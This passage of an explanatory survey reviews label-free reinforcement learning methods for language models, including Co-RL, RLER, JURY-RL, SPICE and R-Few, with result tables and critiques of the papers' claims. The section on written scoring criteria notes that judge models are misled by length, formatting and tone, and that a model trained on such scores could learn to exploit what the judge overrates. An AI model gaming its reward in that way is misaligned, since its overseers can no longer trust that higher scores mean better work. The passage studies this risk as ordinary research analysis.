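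*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models side by side. Each model answers every question 12 times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other model. Suppose model A gives the eight answers in the earlier remainder example, while model B mostly gives the correct answer, "13". Each of A's two correct rollouts then gets an advantage of +1.73, just as it would with true labels. But A's most common answer, "4", becomes the pseudo-label for B, so A's error can also spread to B.

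Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one correct and one wrong answer. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the models' starting chances of answering correctly, training leads to

$$\begin{cases} \text{both always right} & \text{if } p_A + p_B > 1 \\ \text{both always wrong} & \text{if } p_A + p_B < 1 \end{cases}$$

A model that trains on its own votes needs to start with a better than 50% chance of answering a question correctly. In one example, model A has a 90% chance and model B a 20% chance on half of the questions, and the chances are reversed on the other half. If the models trained separately, each would end up right on half of the questions, but if they exchanged votes, both would end up right on all of them.

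Yang and colleagues emphasise that the exchange creates more starting points from which both models become right. By the same formula, it creates equally many from which both become wrong. If A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 30% chance, separate training would make A right and B wrong, but exchanging votes would make both wrong. The exchange therefore helps overall only if the model that is right tends to be more confident than the one that is wrong. On the remainder question, where A has a 25% chance of being right, B would need a chance above 75% for both to become right.

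This condition seems to have held often enough in the experiments. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and science. The two smaller models trained together, as did the two larger ones. One model in each pair received rephrased questions.

| Model | Before training | Own votes | Exchanged votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
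| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Exchanging votes added 3.0 to 7.9 points. It also beat training on correct answers, but only by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and some of the benchmarks have fewer than 200 questions.

Training two models takes twice the computation of training one, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately on their own votes. They then had each pair vote on the test questions, with eight rollouts per question. The pairs that had exchanged votes during training scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than those trained separately, so neither the extra computation nor voting at test time explains the gain.

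*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a test that did not use reinforcement learning. A model learned to imitate those of its own solutions that matched a chosen answer. Its MATH-500 score rose by 1.5 points when a majority vote among its own solutions chose the answer, 4.5 points when other models chose it, and 5.5 points with true answers.

### How independent two models are

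Models can correct each other only where their mistakes differ. Yang and colleagues tested how often they differ before any reinforcement learning, by giving pairs of models 500 problems from MATH and allowing each model one attempt per problem. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were both right or both wrong on 69% of the problems. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 50%.

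Some of this overlap is harmless, because two models can get a hard problem wrong in different ways. It is more dangerous when both give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often this happened, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with itself | 187 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B | 198 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini | 223 | 20 |
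| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 185 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with itself | 127 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 143 | 9 |

Pairing Qwen with Llama cut the number of shared wrong answers by about half for the smaller model and by almost two-thirds for the larger one. Pairing Qwen with MiniCPM3 made no difference, so a model from another company is not automatically an independent check.

Across 12 runs, pairs of models that disagreed more also gained more compared with training each model on its own votes. By the end of training, the two models' majority answers agreed on 80% of questions when both came from the same family and on 68% when they came from different families.

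These measurements cover only mathematics, and Yang and colleagues did not measure stereotypes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they may share stereotypes even when they make different mistakes in algebra.

The rewards in Co-RL are label-free, since they use no correct answers or human ratings. But the method depends on the partner model's earlier training, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the rephrased questions.

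### Pooling the votes

Tan and colleagues, who proposed the three measures of reward error described earlier, also developed RLER, which pools the votes of two models with equal weight. For a question with two possible answers, the pooled vote favours the correct one when $p_A + p_B > 1$, the same condition as in Co-RL. RLER also blends the pooled vote with a softer reward based on each answer's share, leaves out some rollouts, and finally merges the two models into one.

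Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5% on the six benchmarks in the earlier comparison when trained with RLER, compared with 33.0% when trained with ordinary voting and 38.9% with true answers. RLER also preserved more variety, as the model found at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 52.8% of problems, compared with 47.1% after ordinary voting. When Tan and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, performance fell most without the second model.

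When RLER's pooled vote was wrong, leaving out some rollouts lowered the noise rate from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward signal was still wrong. The experiments also used only Qwen2.5 models, and Yang and colleagues found that models from one family tend to fail on the same problems. RLER needs no labels, but drawing both models from one family limits how much new information it adds.

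### A second model's view of the wording

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using Cross-Model Entropy, which rewards text that a second model rates as highly probable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the trained models' responses to 805 open-ended requests with those of their starting versions. The trained models' win rates ranged from 52.5% to 71.4%, counting ties as half a win. The two models that had already been trained to follow instructions improved least.

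Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with different verifiers to find out how much the second model contributed. The win rate was 55.8% with a verifier that had random weights, 63.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own verifier, and 70.0% with a larger Gemma model. About two-thirds of the improvement with Gemma over an even 50% (13 of 20 points) therefore required no knowledge from another model.

Gorbett and Shirazi's OLMo model clearly lost to a version trained with direct preference optimisation, winning 44.0% of comparisons over 805 requests. This result does not support their claim that their method matches direct preference optimisation.

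The method could miss any bias that the verifier and the judges share. All are language models, and if they all favor fluent, confident prose, that bias would raise the win rate without making the answers more accurate. The false claims about Canberra in the earlier example show this risk. Training uses no human ratings directly, but the Gemma verifier is instruction-tuned, so earlier human feedback may still influence the reward.

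### Proofs and arithmetic

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to propose an answer and the proof assistant Lean to check it. Other software first translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean's formal language and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1. If Lean accepts no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or search may have failed.

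A fallback rule called ResZero then sets the rewards. Let α be the majority answer's share of the rollouts, and let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority rollouts that give the same answer as minority rollout i. With $\bar{z}$ as the average of these shares and c = 0.01, the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i - \bar{z}) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{for a minority answer} \\ -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \end{cases}$$

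In the remainder example, a faithful translation of "4" has no proof, so the fallback applies. Each correct "13" gets an advantage of +1.20, the "7" gets −2.26, and each "4" gets −0.03. The rule barely penalises the wrong majority here, although Chen and colleagues write that it applies the most pressure when the model is confidently wrong. It mainly encourages the second most common answer, which happens to be correct. If two rollouts had answered "7" and only one "13", it would have encouraged "7". If all eight had answered "4", every reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

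The table compares different fallbacks after training on MATH. It shows average accuracy in per cent on nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, otherwise a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Lean, otherwise the majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
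| Lean, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

With ResZero, the method performed nearly as well as training on true answers for all three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Lean check alone accounted for most of the gain over plain voting. For the other two models, most or all of the gain came from the fallback.

One row of results makes the size of these gains less certain. It reports a version that rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean confirms it, which is the same as plain voting according to the paper's formula. Yet the two differ by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues say the lower scores show the danger of rewarding unverified majorities, but plain voting rewards them too. Unless the runs differed in some other way, chance can move these scores by more than JURY-RL's lead over voting. A conference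 summary of *JURY-RL* reports that the method also beats majority voting when a model trains on the test questions.

The check is also less reliable than a formal proof might suggest. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. But it rejected 12% of correct answers, while the judge rejected about 4%. Chen and colleagues trace the errors to the steps before Lean checks the proof, such as translation. If the translator repeatedly mistranslates one kind of problem, the errors could consistently push training in the wrong direction.

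A model's check of its own arithmetic, as in the Countdown experiment described earlier, is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. Reward accuracy recovered in that experiment, which He and colleagues regard as preliminary evidence that models can keep improving on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. But the experiment covers one kind of puzzle, and a short program could have checked every solution without error.

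Both methods are label-free, although JURY-RL needs software that can write formal proofs. Neither would detect a social bias that leaves the answer correct.

### Answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from existing text. The same model acts as a proposer, which reads a document and writes a question with an answer based on it, and as a solver, which has to answer without seeing the document. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer at first wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later in training, it wrote one about how far away a star must be for an alien moon to eclipse it perfectly.

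If p is the share of attempts that match the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The reward is 1 when half of the attempts match, 0.82 when a quarter do and 0.04 when none do. A question counts as valid if it has the right format, so these rules don't test whether the document supports the answer. If the proposer misreads the document, or the document is wrong, the solver learns the error.

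With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them, so the documents accounted for 3.2 of the 8.1 points gained. The full system reached 44.9% in the main comparison. The score was 43.0% when a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed fixed wrote the questions.

The choice of documents strongly affected which skills improved. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the starting averages calculated from the individual scores.

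| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Documents can therefore widen the range of tasks in a training loop, but they also introduce the preferences of whoever selects them. Liu and colleagues tested only accuracy, so their results don't show whether stereotypes in the documents affected the model.

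Nobody writes questions or marks answers for SPICE, but its answers are supposed to come from text that people wrote, so the method is closer to finding labels than to doing without them. He and colleagues list other ways to get rewards from text, such as DuPO, in which a model reconstructs an original input from its own output and earns a higher reward for a closer match.

### A small set of human examples

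In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present R-Few as only partly label-free. They drew questions and answers at random from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 examples from the web. The proposer receives between zero and five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human examples and the generated questions, keeping only those of medium difficulty. A majority vote still supplies the answers to the generated questions.

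The table shows average accuracy in per cent on nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a comparison model that trained on the full collection.

| Method | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

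R-Few beat R-Zero, but the two methods differ in several ways, including how they select questions. The two versions of R-Few differ only in the number of examples, so comparing them shows more clearly what the examples contributed. Using five times as many examples added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Yu and colleagues say that R-Few delays the point at which R-Zero stops improving, but they don't claim that it removes the limit.

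The examples can also be biased. They keep appearing in the proposer's prompts, so a lopsided choice of topics or a repeated stereotype would keep influencing new questions. Random sampling adds no further skew on average, but it reproduces any skew already in WebInstruct.

### Written scoring criteria

Essays and advice have no answer that can be checked with Lean or against a document, so a model usually has to judge them. Yu and colleagues, who made the seed-data proposal, found that written scoring criteria made such judges harder to mislead. The table shows how often four of the nine judges chose the better response, first without criteria and then with them, in 50 comparisons each for length, formatting and tone.

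| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30 → 68 | 28 → 74 | 50 → 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62 → 78 | 50 → 76 | 50 → 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56 → 76 | 46 → 82 | 48 → 94 |
| RM-R1 | 58 → 78 | 34 → 50 | 50 → 66 |

Guessing would score 50%. Without criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse than guessing on length and formatting, so these features misled it. All nine judges improved with criteria, but RM-R1, a model designed to provide rewards, still did no better than guessing on formatting.

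The comparisons were chosen to mislead the judges, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary responses. Training a model on a judge's scores could raise them again, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on the judges' scores. Criteria can also introduce a new bias, as the quality score in Language Self-Play may have done.

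Whether this approach counts as label-free depends on who writes the criteria. If people write them, human judgement shapes every reward, even though nobody rates individual responses. If a model writes them, its preferences may again influence the rewards.

Criteria could name a social bias directly, but they would be hard to apply to one response at a time. A single story about a female nurse is not evidence of a stereotype, because the pattern appears only across many stories. The judge would have to score a whole batch together, which Yu and colleagues did not test.
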